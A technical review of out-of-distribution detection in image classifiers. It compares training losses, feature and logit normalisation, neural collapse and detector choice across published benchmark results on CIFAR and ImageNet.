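The architecture, the image size and all the datasets changed along with the pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Satellite images are also easier to tell from flower photographs than CIFAR-10 images are from CIFAR-100 images. The experiment had no pair of datasets as similar in content as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it provides little evidence about near-OOD detection.

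Earlier results by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), which Pearce and colleagues list in an appendix, are closer to a controlled test because CIFAR-10 remained the ID dataset. Pretraining raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.8% to 95.7% on SVHN, and from 77.6% to 83.8% over a range of OOD data. These gains are much smaller, and they could come from less extrapolation or less overlap, since softmax confidence cannot distinguish the two.

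Fine-tuning may undo part of the benefit. Yang and colleagues argue that a pretrained network loses information about domains when fine-tuned on a single domain, whether it starts from ImageNet weights or from DINOv2. With MSP, their fine-tuned ResNet-50s had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains, while Pearce and colleagues reported near-perfect detection on a similar task. The difference could come from the networks, the datasets or the length of fine-tuning.

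On harder data, overlap seems to shrink slowly with scale, since even the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest DINOv2 model. For all twelve models that Li and colleagues compared, the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and selecting directions recovered much of the difference. Even large models' features therefore contain information that the usual scores don't use, as Rabinowitz and colleagues also found with COSTARR.

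In a comparison of 54 models, MSP's AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy among the weaker models. On ImageNet-OOD, results varied more widely among models with an accuracy of around 75% or more, and their pretraining data mattered more. The best results came from networks whose pretraining on ImageNet-21K had included the classes meant to be unknown, as we would expect if overlap depends on whether training encouraged a network to represent a class.

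### Other evidence from ImageNet networks

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots the distributions of last-hidden-layer activations for ID and OOD images in four ImageNet networks, but does not measure their overlap directly. In a ResNet-50, the ID activations resembled the positive half of a Gaussian and the OOD activations the positive half of a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and a longer tail. In a ViT-B/16, both distributions looked roughly Gaussian.

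Histograms of single activations can make overlap look worse than it is, because they cannot show whether whole feature vectors overlap. Suppose 512 independent features each differ between ID and OOD by a tenth of a standard deviation. For any one feature, the two histograms look almost identical and the AUROC is 53%. Adding all the features raises the AUROC to 94.5%.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on microscopy images and on rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. Activation patterns varied much more between images of these two concepts than between images of familiar classes, and the models assigned the images many unrelated labels. The dogs, by contrast, gathered around the cat cluster. The microscopy and rangoli results suggest that images of an unfamiliar concept need not gather in one region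 of feature space. They don't show whether each image landed inside some ID cluster or outside all of them.

### Is the loss, the labels or the training data responsible?

In their main experiment, Pearce and colleagues used the same architecture for all five datasets and trained every network with softmax and cross-entropy. The estimated overlap still ranged from 0.5 points for MNIST to 17.5 for CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy alone can't explain that range. The training images, labels and OOD images all differed between datasets, so these results don't show which of them mattered most.

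When trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including both cats and dogs, the ResNet-18s of Pearce and colleagues reached an accuracy of 93.5%. If cats and dogs had indistinguishable features, accuracy could not exceed 90%, because the network would get at least half of the images in those two classes wrong. So neither the loss nor the architecture prevents a ResNet-18 from telling cats and dogs apart once it has labelled examples of both. Adding the missing class to the training set changes both the images and the labels, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

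One way to separate them is to keep the images and learn the features without labels. Li and colleagues include a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with DINO, a label-free method. These are the shares of OOD images, in per cent, that MSP accepted at the usual threshold:

| OOD dataset | Supervised ResNet-50 | DINO ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Textures | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| iNaturalist | 70.3 | 64.4 |

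Learning the features without labels made little consistent difference. The test is indirect because MSP needs class outputs, so the final layer must still have been trained with labels. MSP's errors also come from both extrapolation and overlapping features, and the test doesn't separate the two.

Learning without labels can even create overlap. Yang et al. (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that OOD detection without labels fails when the learning objective shares no information with the ID labels, a condition they call label blindness. For example, a network that learns to recognise only the lighting in photographs of animals need not learn features that separate known species from unknown ones. They also found such failures in experiments with existing label-free methods.

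To test whether cross-entropy causes more overlap than other losses, one would have to train the same architecture on the same labelled images with each loss and compare the oracles' AUROCs. The single-domain experiments by Yang and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the loss, because their cross-entropy network started from ImageNet weights, while their ResNet trained with the supervised contrastive loss started from random weights. The contrastive network still had an FPR95 of 32.9% on other domains with the nearest-neighbour detector, but detection scores also depend on how well each detector suits the features.

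## Does making classes more compact improve detection?

Researchers who changed how compact the classes are got mixed results for detection. Harun and colleagues made the last layers of their networks collapse more strongly and detected more OOD images, whereas Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, got better detection after removing a penalty on within-class variance. Other methods improve detection by controlling the length of the feature vector or of the logits, but their effects on compactness are less clear.

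### Collapse in the last layers, variety in the earlier ones

Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17, an older type of convolutional network, on a hundred ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). For each layer, they measured NC1, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, which is lower when the classes are more collapsed. The more collapsed a layer was, the better it detected images from four OOD datasets (a correlation of 0.77) and the worse it did at transfer, which here means learning to classify the OOD images from the layer's features (a correlation of −0.60).

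This doesn't show that collapse causes good detection, because later layers, which are usually more collapsed, also respond to larger parts of the image. Pearce and colleagues attributed better detection in deeper networks to these larger regions.

To get both abilities from one network, Harun and colleagues split it into two parts. The encoder provides features for transfer, and a projector on top of it provides features for classification and detection. The encoder's training includes a term that keeps features apart:

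L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ||z_n − z_i||

Here z_n is the encoder's feature vector for image n, scaled to length one, and N is the number of images in the batch. An image whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away contributes 2.3, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.6, so the penalty grows without limit as features merge. The formula comes from an estimate of the feature distribution's entropy, which falls to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a point. The training loss is cross-entropy plus 0.05 times this term.

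The projector is meant to do the opposite. It has two layers, and Harun and colleagues freeze the weights of each one as a simplex ETF:

√(D/(D−1)) (I − 11ᵀ/D)

where D is the layer's width, I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. They then scale the output to length one. Applied to a vector with D entries, this matrix just subtracts the average entry and multiplies by a number slightly above 1. It hardly changes distances, so the frozen weights can't pull a class together by themselves. The contraction must also depend on what the encoder learns to feed into the projector, on any activation function between the layers, and on the scaling at the end.

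The table gives NC1 and then FPR95 in per cent, using the energy score and averaging over eight OOD datasets:

| Architecture | Standard network | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 / 94.9 | 2.18 / 87.6 | 0.39 / 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 / 97.4 | 1.76 / 86.2 | 0.34 / 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 2.47 / 90.2 | 5.77 / 90.9 | 2.75 / 83.2 |

In all three architectures, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder and detects out-of-distribution data better, but its features transfer less well to new classes. With the VGG17, a classifier trained on the projector's features misclassified 66.4% of images from new classes, compared with 41.9% for the encoder and 49.5% for the standard network.

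The improvement over the standard networks looks large partly because those networks did unusually poorly. The standard VGG17 and ResNet-18 did no better than guessing, since a random score would also accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold. The energy score may be partly responsible. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy, so training does not constrain that constant. The OOD data are also questionable because they include ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Some of these images may show classes that the network was trained on.

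### Where collapse and detection part ways

The same table contains evidence against a simple link between collapse and detection. The VGG17 and ResNet-18 encoders are less collapsed than the corresponding standard networks, yet they accept fewer OOD images. The ViT-Tiny projector is also slightly less collapsed than the standard ViT-Tiny, and does 7 points better at detection.

Harun and colleagues also varied the design of the VGG17's projector. These are the results, from most to least collapsed:

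| Projector | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, wider | 0.320 | 69.7 |
| Frozen, one layer | 0.375 | 87.4 |
| Frozen, two layers (the main design) | 0.393 | 65.1 |
| Trainable | 0.498 | 74.0 |
| Frozen, without scaling to length one | 0.579 | 68.9 |

Freezing the projector lowered FPR95 by 8.9 points compared with the trainable version, and scaling to length one lowered it by 3.8. Both changes also lowered NC1, so each comparison supports the idea that collapse helps. Across all five designs, however, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is −0.19, so the more collapsed projectors did slightly worse, if anything. The one-layer projector is a little more collapsed than the main design but accepts 22 percentage points more of the OOD images. Five networks are too few to rule out a relationship, but they show that NC1 can be low while detection is poor.

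The benefit of freezing the projector may also come partly from better classification. The network with a trainable projector misclassified 15.1% of ID images, compared with 12.6% for the network with a frozen projector.

Making the encoder less collapsed helped the detector built on it. When Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself, the encoder's NC1 rose from 1.40 to 2.18 and the projector's FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 65.1%. Adding the entropy term lowered FPR95 from 67.5% to 65.1%. These experiments support the two-part design more than the claim that collapse itself improves detection. They are compatible with a different explanation, in which a detector benefits from varied information in the earlier layers and a final stage that puts it into a form the score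 can use.

### Scaling the features to length one

L2 normalisation divides a feature vector by its length, z/||z||. Harun and colleagues and Ray both cite earlier work by Jarrod Haas and colleagues for the finding that it induces neural collapse and improves OOD detection, but they draw opposite conclusions about compactness from their own experiments. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), a later paper by Haas's group, argues instead that detection improves because normalisation frees the length of the feature vector from the constraints of neural collapse.

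Haas and colleagues normalise the features during training, switch this off at test time, and use the length ||z|| as the score. An image with a short feature vector counts as OOD. Their argument starts from the gradient. With normalised features, the loss depends only on the direction of z, so its gradient with respect to z is at right angles to z:

∂L/∂z · z = 0

A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. For example, the vector z = (3, 4) has length 5, and a step of length 1 at right angles to it increases its length to √26, or about 5.10. Normalisation removes the extra length before the network computes the next loss, so the growth does not affect the loss. Feature vectors that training moves a lot should therefore end up long.

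This argument is not a proof, because gradient descent changes the weights rather than the feature vectors. Haas and colleagues tested the argument by sorting CIFAR-10 images by the final length of their feature vectors and tracing how far the vectors had moved from epoch to epoch. The longest vectors had moved the most. Without normalisation this pattern disappeared, and in a network trained for 60 epochs it reversed.

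They then compared the length of the feature vector as a score in networks trained with and without normalisation. The AUROCs, in per cent, are for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | SVHN, without / with | CIFAR-100, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.4 / 95.8 | 84.4 / 88.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 / 97.4 | 81.0 / 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 / 98.6 | 77.7 / 90.4 |

The networks without normalisation trained for 350 epochs and those with it for only 60 or 100, yet their classification accuracies differed by at most 1.1 points. The result for ResNet-18 was fairly stable, with AUROC on SVHN ranging from 96.3% to 98.6% over fifteen training runs with normalisation.

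This comparison overstates the benefit of normalisation, though, because feature length is a poor score for an ordinary classifier. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that MSP on a ResNet-18 trained with plain cross-entropy reaches 91.5% on SVHN and 87.2% on CIFAR-100. Compared with MSP, the normalised ResNet-18's advantage falls from 19.6 points to about 6 on SVHN, and from 7.7 to 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The training recipes differ, so these figures are rough, but most of the benefit seems to be on far-OOD data.

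Haas and colleagues attribute the fact that feature length detects out-of-distribution images poorly in ordinary networks to neural collapse, which makes all class means equally long. They suggest that a network does this by learning filters that produce vectors of similar length for any image. Consistent with this, the vectors from their ordinary ResNet-18 had similar average lengths for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and noise. With normalisation, the vectors for CIFAR-10 were much longer than the others and varied more in length.

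One result from Haas and colleagues doesn't fit this account. Training an ordinary ResNet-18 for 350 epochs instead of 60 should produce more collapse, and they say it did, but the AUROC of feature length on SVHN rose from 65.6% to 77.8%. Longer training also improves the features in general, which could have outweighed any harm from collapse.

The two accounts of normalisation are compatible because a feature vector's direction and length can behave differently. Haas and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training with normalised features and weights leads to neural collapse in the directions of the feature vectors. Two cat images whose feature vectors point the same way but have lengths of 10 and 40 are 30 apart before normalisation and coincide after it. Normalised training can thus make a class compact in direction while its raw feature vectors spread out in length. Haas and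 colleagues' score uses only length, which Harun and colleagues' projector discards, so the gain Haas and colleagues found is not evidence that more compact raw features help.

T2FNorm (train-time feature normalisation) applies the same change, and Haas and colleagues describe it as the same method, proposed concurrently. The two papers are therefore evidence for a single mechanism, and any difference between their results must come from details such as the scaling constant, the training recipe or the score.

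### Scaling the logits to length one

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, normalises the logits instead of the features. If s is the vector of logits, its loss is

L = −log [exp(s_y / (τ||s||)) / Σ_j exp(s_j / (τ||s||))]

where τ is a fixed temperature. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the first class gets a probability of 0.986. Logits of 8, 4 and 2 give the same probability, so a network can reduce this loss only by changing their direction.

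Ding and colleagues compared LogitNorm with cross-entropy and with their own extension, ELogitNorm, using the OpenOOD datasets. The table gives MSP's AUROC in per cent, for near-OOD and then far-OOD data:

| ID data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 96.7 | 92.9 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 79.7 / 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 83.1 / 93.6 |
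| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.6 / 91.5 | 76.9 / 93.2 |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four ID datasets, but near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. It also classified slightly fewer ID images correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 100 epochs was 94.3%, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy.

Ding and colleagues report two kinds of collapse in LogitNorm networks. In dimensional collapse, the ID features lose variety. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the features varied mainly along a few directions and had almost no variance along several others. In origin collapse, OOD features gather near the origin. This also happens with plain cross-entropy, but Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

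Neural collapse is different from having features that vary along only a few directions, since such features could still be spread out within each class. It is also different from having OOD features near the origin and ID features far from it. When features are arranged that way, a detector that uses feature length should work well, as it did for Haas and colleagues.

The argument that LogitNorm encourages origin collapse is weak. Ding and colleagues claim that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to that of the feature vector, and they give upper and lower bounds to support this. The lower bound fails when there are more features than classes, because a long feature vector can then lie entirely in directions that the final layer discards, which makes the logits zero. Their plots do show the two lengths rising together in practice. But even strict proportionality would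 not move features towards the origin, since shortening the logit vector doesn't change LogitNorm's loss. If anything, training steps should lengthen the logit vector, according to Haas and colleagues' argument.

ELogitNorm replaces τ||s|| with the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries of the predicted class c:

D(z) = 1/(K−1) Σ_{j≠c} (s_c − s_j) / ||w_c − w_j||

If the biases are zero, doubling z doubles both D(z) and the logits, so this loss also doesn't depend on the length of z. It handles direction differently and needs no temperature. Ding and colleagues found that features trained with it had variance spread more evenly over the available directions.

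Preventing dimensional collapse did not always improve detection. SCALE rescales the activations of the last hidden layer before computing an energy score. ELogitNorm raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 82.6% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 84.8% to 80.8% on ImageNet-200. The nearest-neighbour detector improved from 81.6% to 82.7% on the same ImageNet-200 near-OOD images.

LogitNorm also shows that good detection does not require good calibration. On CIFAR-10, the softmax probabilities from its raw logits had an average calibration error of 58.7%, compared with 3.3% for cross-entropy. Since the network was right about 94% of the time, its confidence on ID images must have been far too low. MSP can still separate ID from OOD images in such a network if the OOD images get even lower confidence. Dividing the logits by τ||s|| at test time, as in training, reduced the calibration error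 to 4.1%.

### Penalising spread directly

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added centre loss, which penalises distance from the class centre. The detector combines features from the network's second and fourth stages, scales them to length one and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small second network, the calibration head, then combines this distance with the similarity to the class means and the softmax entropy to produce a final score.

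These are the AUROCs with and without centre loss:

| OOD data | With centre loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
| CIFAR-100 (50 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10) | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

Detection was worse with centre loss on all three datasets, while classification accuracy was slightly higher (93.4% against 93.1%). Ray concludes that centre loss significantly harms OOD detection.

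The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The table compares one training run with centre loss and one without. Over five runs, the version with centre loss had an average AUROC of 0.9337 with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the difference of 0.0117 is only about 1.4 standard deviations. Ray reports no repeated runs without centre loss. Ray also trained the calibration head on 5,000 SVHN images and Gaussian noise. The SVHN and noise images used for testing were different, but only CIFAR-100 was a new kind of OOD data for the detector, and the difference there was 1.2 points.

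Ray offers two possible explanations. One is that tight clusters make it harder to detect OOD features between them. This is geometrically odd unless the OOD features move too, because shrinking the clusters leaves more empty space between them. The other is that centre loss distorts the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance uses. That could happen if centre loss contracts the features of training images more than those of new images. The detector estimates the covariance from the training images, so ordinary test images would then appear unusually far from their class.

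Ray's drop of 1.2 points is about as small as the changes that Macêdo and colleagues found with entropy as the score. Together, the two experiments suggest that centre loss has little effect on detection either way.

Results with CIDER, a loss that pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, are less favourable to compactness. Ding and colleagues tested it with the nearest-neighbour detector, which they say it was designed for. On CIFAR-10, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 93.0% to 94.7% and left near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC fell from 80.2% to 73.1% and far-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 80.5%. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC fell by 1.0 point and far-OOD AUROC by 2.5 points. A distance-based detector should benefit most from tight, well-separated classes, so these drops are hard to reconcile with the idea that compactness generally improves detection.

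### Recipes that compress the features

Training recipes can change feature geometry even when they weren't designed to. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture and ID data and differed only in their training.

The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among networks up to the standard network's accuracy and −0.08 among more accurate ones. Most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, malicious changes to its input images. One network with strong adversarial training had an accuracy of 56.2% and an average AUROC of 74.5%, while a network from the same series trained without adversarial changes had 75.9% and 88.9%. The rise in detection is therefore mostly a recovery from the effects of adversarial training, and is weak evidence of how detection changes when an ordinary classifier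 improves.

The decline was weak on average but varied between detectors. SCALE and ReAct declined a lot, while GEN, which uses a generalised form of entropy, barely declined. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularisation, such as MixUp and CutMix. They report that these methods compress the feature space, make it sparser and narrow the range of the top logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more.

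MixUp trains on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. For a MixUp image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, cross-entropy is lowest when the two classes get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the cat logit should exceed the dog logit by only log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. For an ordinary cat photograph, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training with MixUp therefore favors small logit gaps on many images, which could explain the narrower range of top logits.

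Features can be compressed in this sense without the classes becoming more compact. If a training recipe halves every feature vector, the feature space shrinks but NC1 stays the same. Detectors tuned to the usual size of activations could perform worse, while nearest-neighbour distances on normalised features would not change. The results of Krumpl and colleagues are therefore better evidence against assuming that compressed features help detection than against making classes more compact.

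### Layers, detectors and the movement of OOD features

The results disagree partly because the detectors use different layers. Harun and colleagues found that energy worked better on the collapsed projector than on the more varied encoder. Ray found that adding features from an earlier stage improved the Mahalanobis detector. Using only the last stage gave an average AUROC of 0.9270, lower than the versions that used both stages, with or without centre loss. So an earlier layer may contain useful information that a score based only on the final logits cannot use.

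The choice of detector also matters. In the analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the share of variance due to the interaction between network and detector rose from 21% to 33% when they left out near-OOD data, on which nearly all detectors struggle. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations at several depths, scored only 1.7 points lower on average with the other networks than with the standard one. It also separated OOD images equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, with an AUROC of 89.7% for both, while MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified images and 67.7% for incorrectly classified ones. A training recipe that makes the network less confident about difficult ID images can therefore hurt MSP even if the OOD features don't change.

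The effect of compactness also depends on whether the class means and the OOD features move as the clusters shrink. Suppose two classes lie on a line, and OOD features with a standard deviation of 2 lie somewhere between them. The score is the position along the line towards the first class, and the AUROC compares that class with the OOD features:

| Change | Class means | Standard deviation of each class | OOD mean | NC1 | AUROC |
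|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 and −4 | 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 92% |
| Clusters shrink | 4 and −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 96% |
| Clusters shrink and class means move closer | 2 and −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 81% |
| Clusters shrink and OOD features approach the first class | 4 and −4 | 1 | 2 | 0.031 | 81% |

In the third row, within-class and between-class variance have both fallen to a quarter of their starting values, so NC1 is unchanged, and detection is worse. This is a risk with a penalty on absolute spread, such as centre loss. In the last row, NC1 has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, but detection is still worse because the network draws OOD images towards the class along with the ID images. For example, a network that learns to map anything with fur and four legs onto a tight "cat" cluster would also map images of dogs there.

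NC1 does not measure OOD features, so it cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. This may be why it fails to predict FPR95 across Harun and colleagues' projectors, and why losses that make classes more compact often help more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. Images of house numbers share few features with animals and vehicles, so a network can make its animal and vehicle classes more compact without moving the house-number images closer to them. Images of closely related animals share many of the features that training pulls together, so they may be pulled toward the classes too.

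## Do other training objectives detect better under equal conditions?

A fair comparison of two losses would train the same network on the same images, with the same augmentation and equal tuning effort, and then apply every detector to every trained network. Using every detector matters because a change in training can help one and hurt another. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues found that adding RegMixup, a variant of MixUp, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 83.3% to 84.1%. It lowered the AUROC of ASH, a detector that removes small activations and rescales the rest, from 82.4% to 79.4%.

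Losses tuned with equal effort can end up with different settings. When Genç and colleagues tuned several losses on CIFAR-100, they chose a learning rate for cross-entropy that was 200 times the one for the triplet loss. A shared learning rate would have severely hurt the performance of at least one of them.

### Four losses on one network

Genç and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with cross-entropy and three other losses under the OpenOOD protocol, five times for each loss and dataset. They used the same optimiser, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs for every loss. They chose the learning rate and each loss's own parameters by accuracy on held-out ID images.

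The prototype loss computes logits from squared distances to learned class prototypes and adds a small centre loss. A squared-distance head acts like a linear one, so the prototype loss is close to cross-entropy with a penalty on the spread of features within each class.

The triplet loss compares an anchor image with another image of its class and with an image of a different class:

L = max(0, D_same − D_other + 1)

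Here D_same and D_other are the squared distances from the anchor's feature vector to those of the same-class image and the other-class image. With values of 0.5 and 1.2, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once D_other exceeds D_same by at least 1, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap widens.

Average precision (AP) loss depends only on rankings. For the class "cat", it sorts images by their cat score. If there are two cats and they rank first and third, the precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83 and the loss is 0.17. In its exact form, this loss does not fall when a network scales up its logits without changing the order.

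Each loss also came with its own OOD score. The triplet networks used the distance to the closest training image and the AP networks used entropy. For cross-entropy and the prototype loss, Genç and colleagues picked MSP or entropy using separate validation images. The table gives ID accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, all in per cent:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
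| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |

On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had the lowest far-OOD AUROC of the four objectives. Triplet loss had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.6 points above cross-entropy, and AP loss had the highest far-OOD AUROC, 1.4 points above cross-entropy. These gaps are small but probably real. A Welch t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.003, without correction for multiple comparisons.

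The order changed with more classes. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy led on near-OOD data and practically tied with triplet loss on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, it led on both, with triplet loss 9.1 points behind on near-OOD data and 6.5 points behind on far-OOD data. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent of the four objectives.

The prototype loss tests the complaint about compactness most directly, because it explicitly pulls features towards a class centre. It did worse than cross-entropy in five of the six OOD comparisons and beat it by 0.3 points in the sixth. However, the weight on the centre term was only 0.01 or 0.001. Genç and colleagues showed the features in t-SNE and UMAP plots but did not measure their geometry, so we don't know whether the classes became more compact.

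The poor results of triplet loss on the larger datasets may have more to do with batch size than with the loss. A CIFAR-10 batch of 128 images has about 13 per class. A CIFAR-100 batch of 128 and an ImageNet-200 batch of 256 average only 1.3 per class, so if the batches were random, many images were the only one from their class. Genç and colleagues similarly suggest that informative triplets become harder to form with many classes. Using the same batch size for every loss therefore probably favoured cross-entropy, which doesn't need pairs of images from the same class.

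### Giving cross-entropy the same kind of detector

Genç and colleagues stress that they compared combinations of a loss and a score, not losses alone. On CIFAR-10, for example, the triplet networks could have an advantage because they used a nearest-neighbour distance as their score, while the cross-entropy networks used entropy.

The results of Zhang and colleagues help to check this, since they also trained ResNet-18s with cross-entropy under OpenOOD but applied a nearest-neighbour detector. These are near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs in per cent:

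| Training and detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, nearest neighbour | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

Cross-entropy is ahead in all six comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 it also beats AP loss on both measures. The two detectors differ in detail, because Genç and colleagues used only the closest training image. The training runs seem comparable, though, since the two studies' AUROCs for cross-entropy networks with a softmax score on CIFAR-10 differed by less than 0.3 points. So triplet loss probably led on CIFAR-10 because of its detector.

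### Supervised contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training has much better published results. Sun and colleagues combined it and cross-entropy with two detectors. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in per cent, averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K:

| Training | Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 37.9 / 86.5 | 87.4 / 55.5 |
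| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbour | 29.2 / 94.6 | 54.7 / 84.4 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis | 16.5 / 97.2 | 63.2 / 80.1 |
| Contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 11.1 / 97.9 | 38.5 / 90.9 |

Contrastive training improved detection over cross-entropy with both detectors on both datasets. With nearest neighbours, it cut FPR95 by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet-1K. But on ImageNet-1K, the choice of detector mattered more. Switching from Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours cut FPR95 by 33 points for cross-entropy and 25 for contrastive training. Cross-entropy with nearest neighbours also beat contrastive training with Mahalanobis distance.

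The training runs were far from equal. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100. On ImageNet-1K, the contrastive network trained for 700 epochs and reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for cross-entropy. The contrastive runs also used batches of 1,024 images, and contrastive methods usually depend on strong augmentation. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain, so the table cannot show how much comes from the loss.

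Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more compact features, but they base this on UMAP plots, which don't reliably show compactness. They also compared the two losses only on OOD datasets that look quite different from CIFAR-10, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. For CIFAR-100 images, they report results only for the contrastive network, which accepted 38.8% of them as in-distribution, more than three times its average on the other datasets. Without a figure for cross-entropy, we can't tell which loss handles near-OOD data better.

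### Independent tests of contrastive methods

In *Large Class Separation is not what you need*, Lu, D'Ascenzi and colleagues (2023) tested networks, mostly ResNet-101s, that were pretrained on ImageNet-1K and not trained further. For each known class in a new dataset, they averaged the features of some example images and compared the features of test images with these averages. The supervised contrastive network had an average AUROC of 52.0%, barely above chance, while an ordinary cross-entropy network had 64.6%. When the test images also differed from the examples in style, such as paintings instead of photographs, the figures were 48.4% and 56.1%.

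Contrastive training's poor results here may again be due to the choice of detector. Lu and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour detector, which raised the average to 76.4% when the styles matched. They list only one such result and don't report contrastive training with nearest neighbours, which worked so well for Sun and colleagues. Even on ordinary photographs, the contrastive network scored 49.6%, so comparing images with class averages may not suit its features.

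Zhang and colleagues tested another contrastive method, CSI, which relies on heavily transformed images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89.5% on near-OOD data and 92.0% on far-OOD data, slightly below cross-entropy with nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100, it classified only 61.6% of ID images correctly, against 77.3% for cross-entropy. Sun and colleagues had reported 94.4% accuracy for CSI on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues got 91.2%, so its accuracy seems to depend on how researchers train it.

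Lu and colleagues did find a case where cross-entropy lost to another loss on the same network. The network takes two images and judges whether they show the same class. The researchers trained it with several losses, including a hinge loss:

L = max(0, δ − lσ)

where σ is the network's score, l is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other pair, and δ is the margin. With δ = 0.01, a matching pair with a score of 0.02 adds nothing to the loss, while cross-entropy would keep pushing its score up. Losses that separated matching pairs from other pairs more widely generally detected OOD images less well, and on photographs cross-entropy did worse than the hinge loss. The task is unusual, however, and the separation concerns two kinds of image pair, not the classes of an ordinary classifier.

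### CIDER and cosine softmax

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) introduces CIDER, a contrastive method designed for OOD detection, and claims superior performance on common benchmarks, including large ones.

The OpenOOD results are less favourable to CIDER. Ding and colleagues report drops on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, though the ImageNet-200 drop is uncertain because CIDER's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points over three runs. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER was 2.1 points worse than cross-entropy with nearest neighbours on near-OOD data, but 2.0 points better on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues give no classification accuracy for CIDER, because it trains without a final linear classifier and its official code has no exact procedure for measuring accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks classified equally well.

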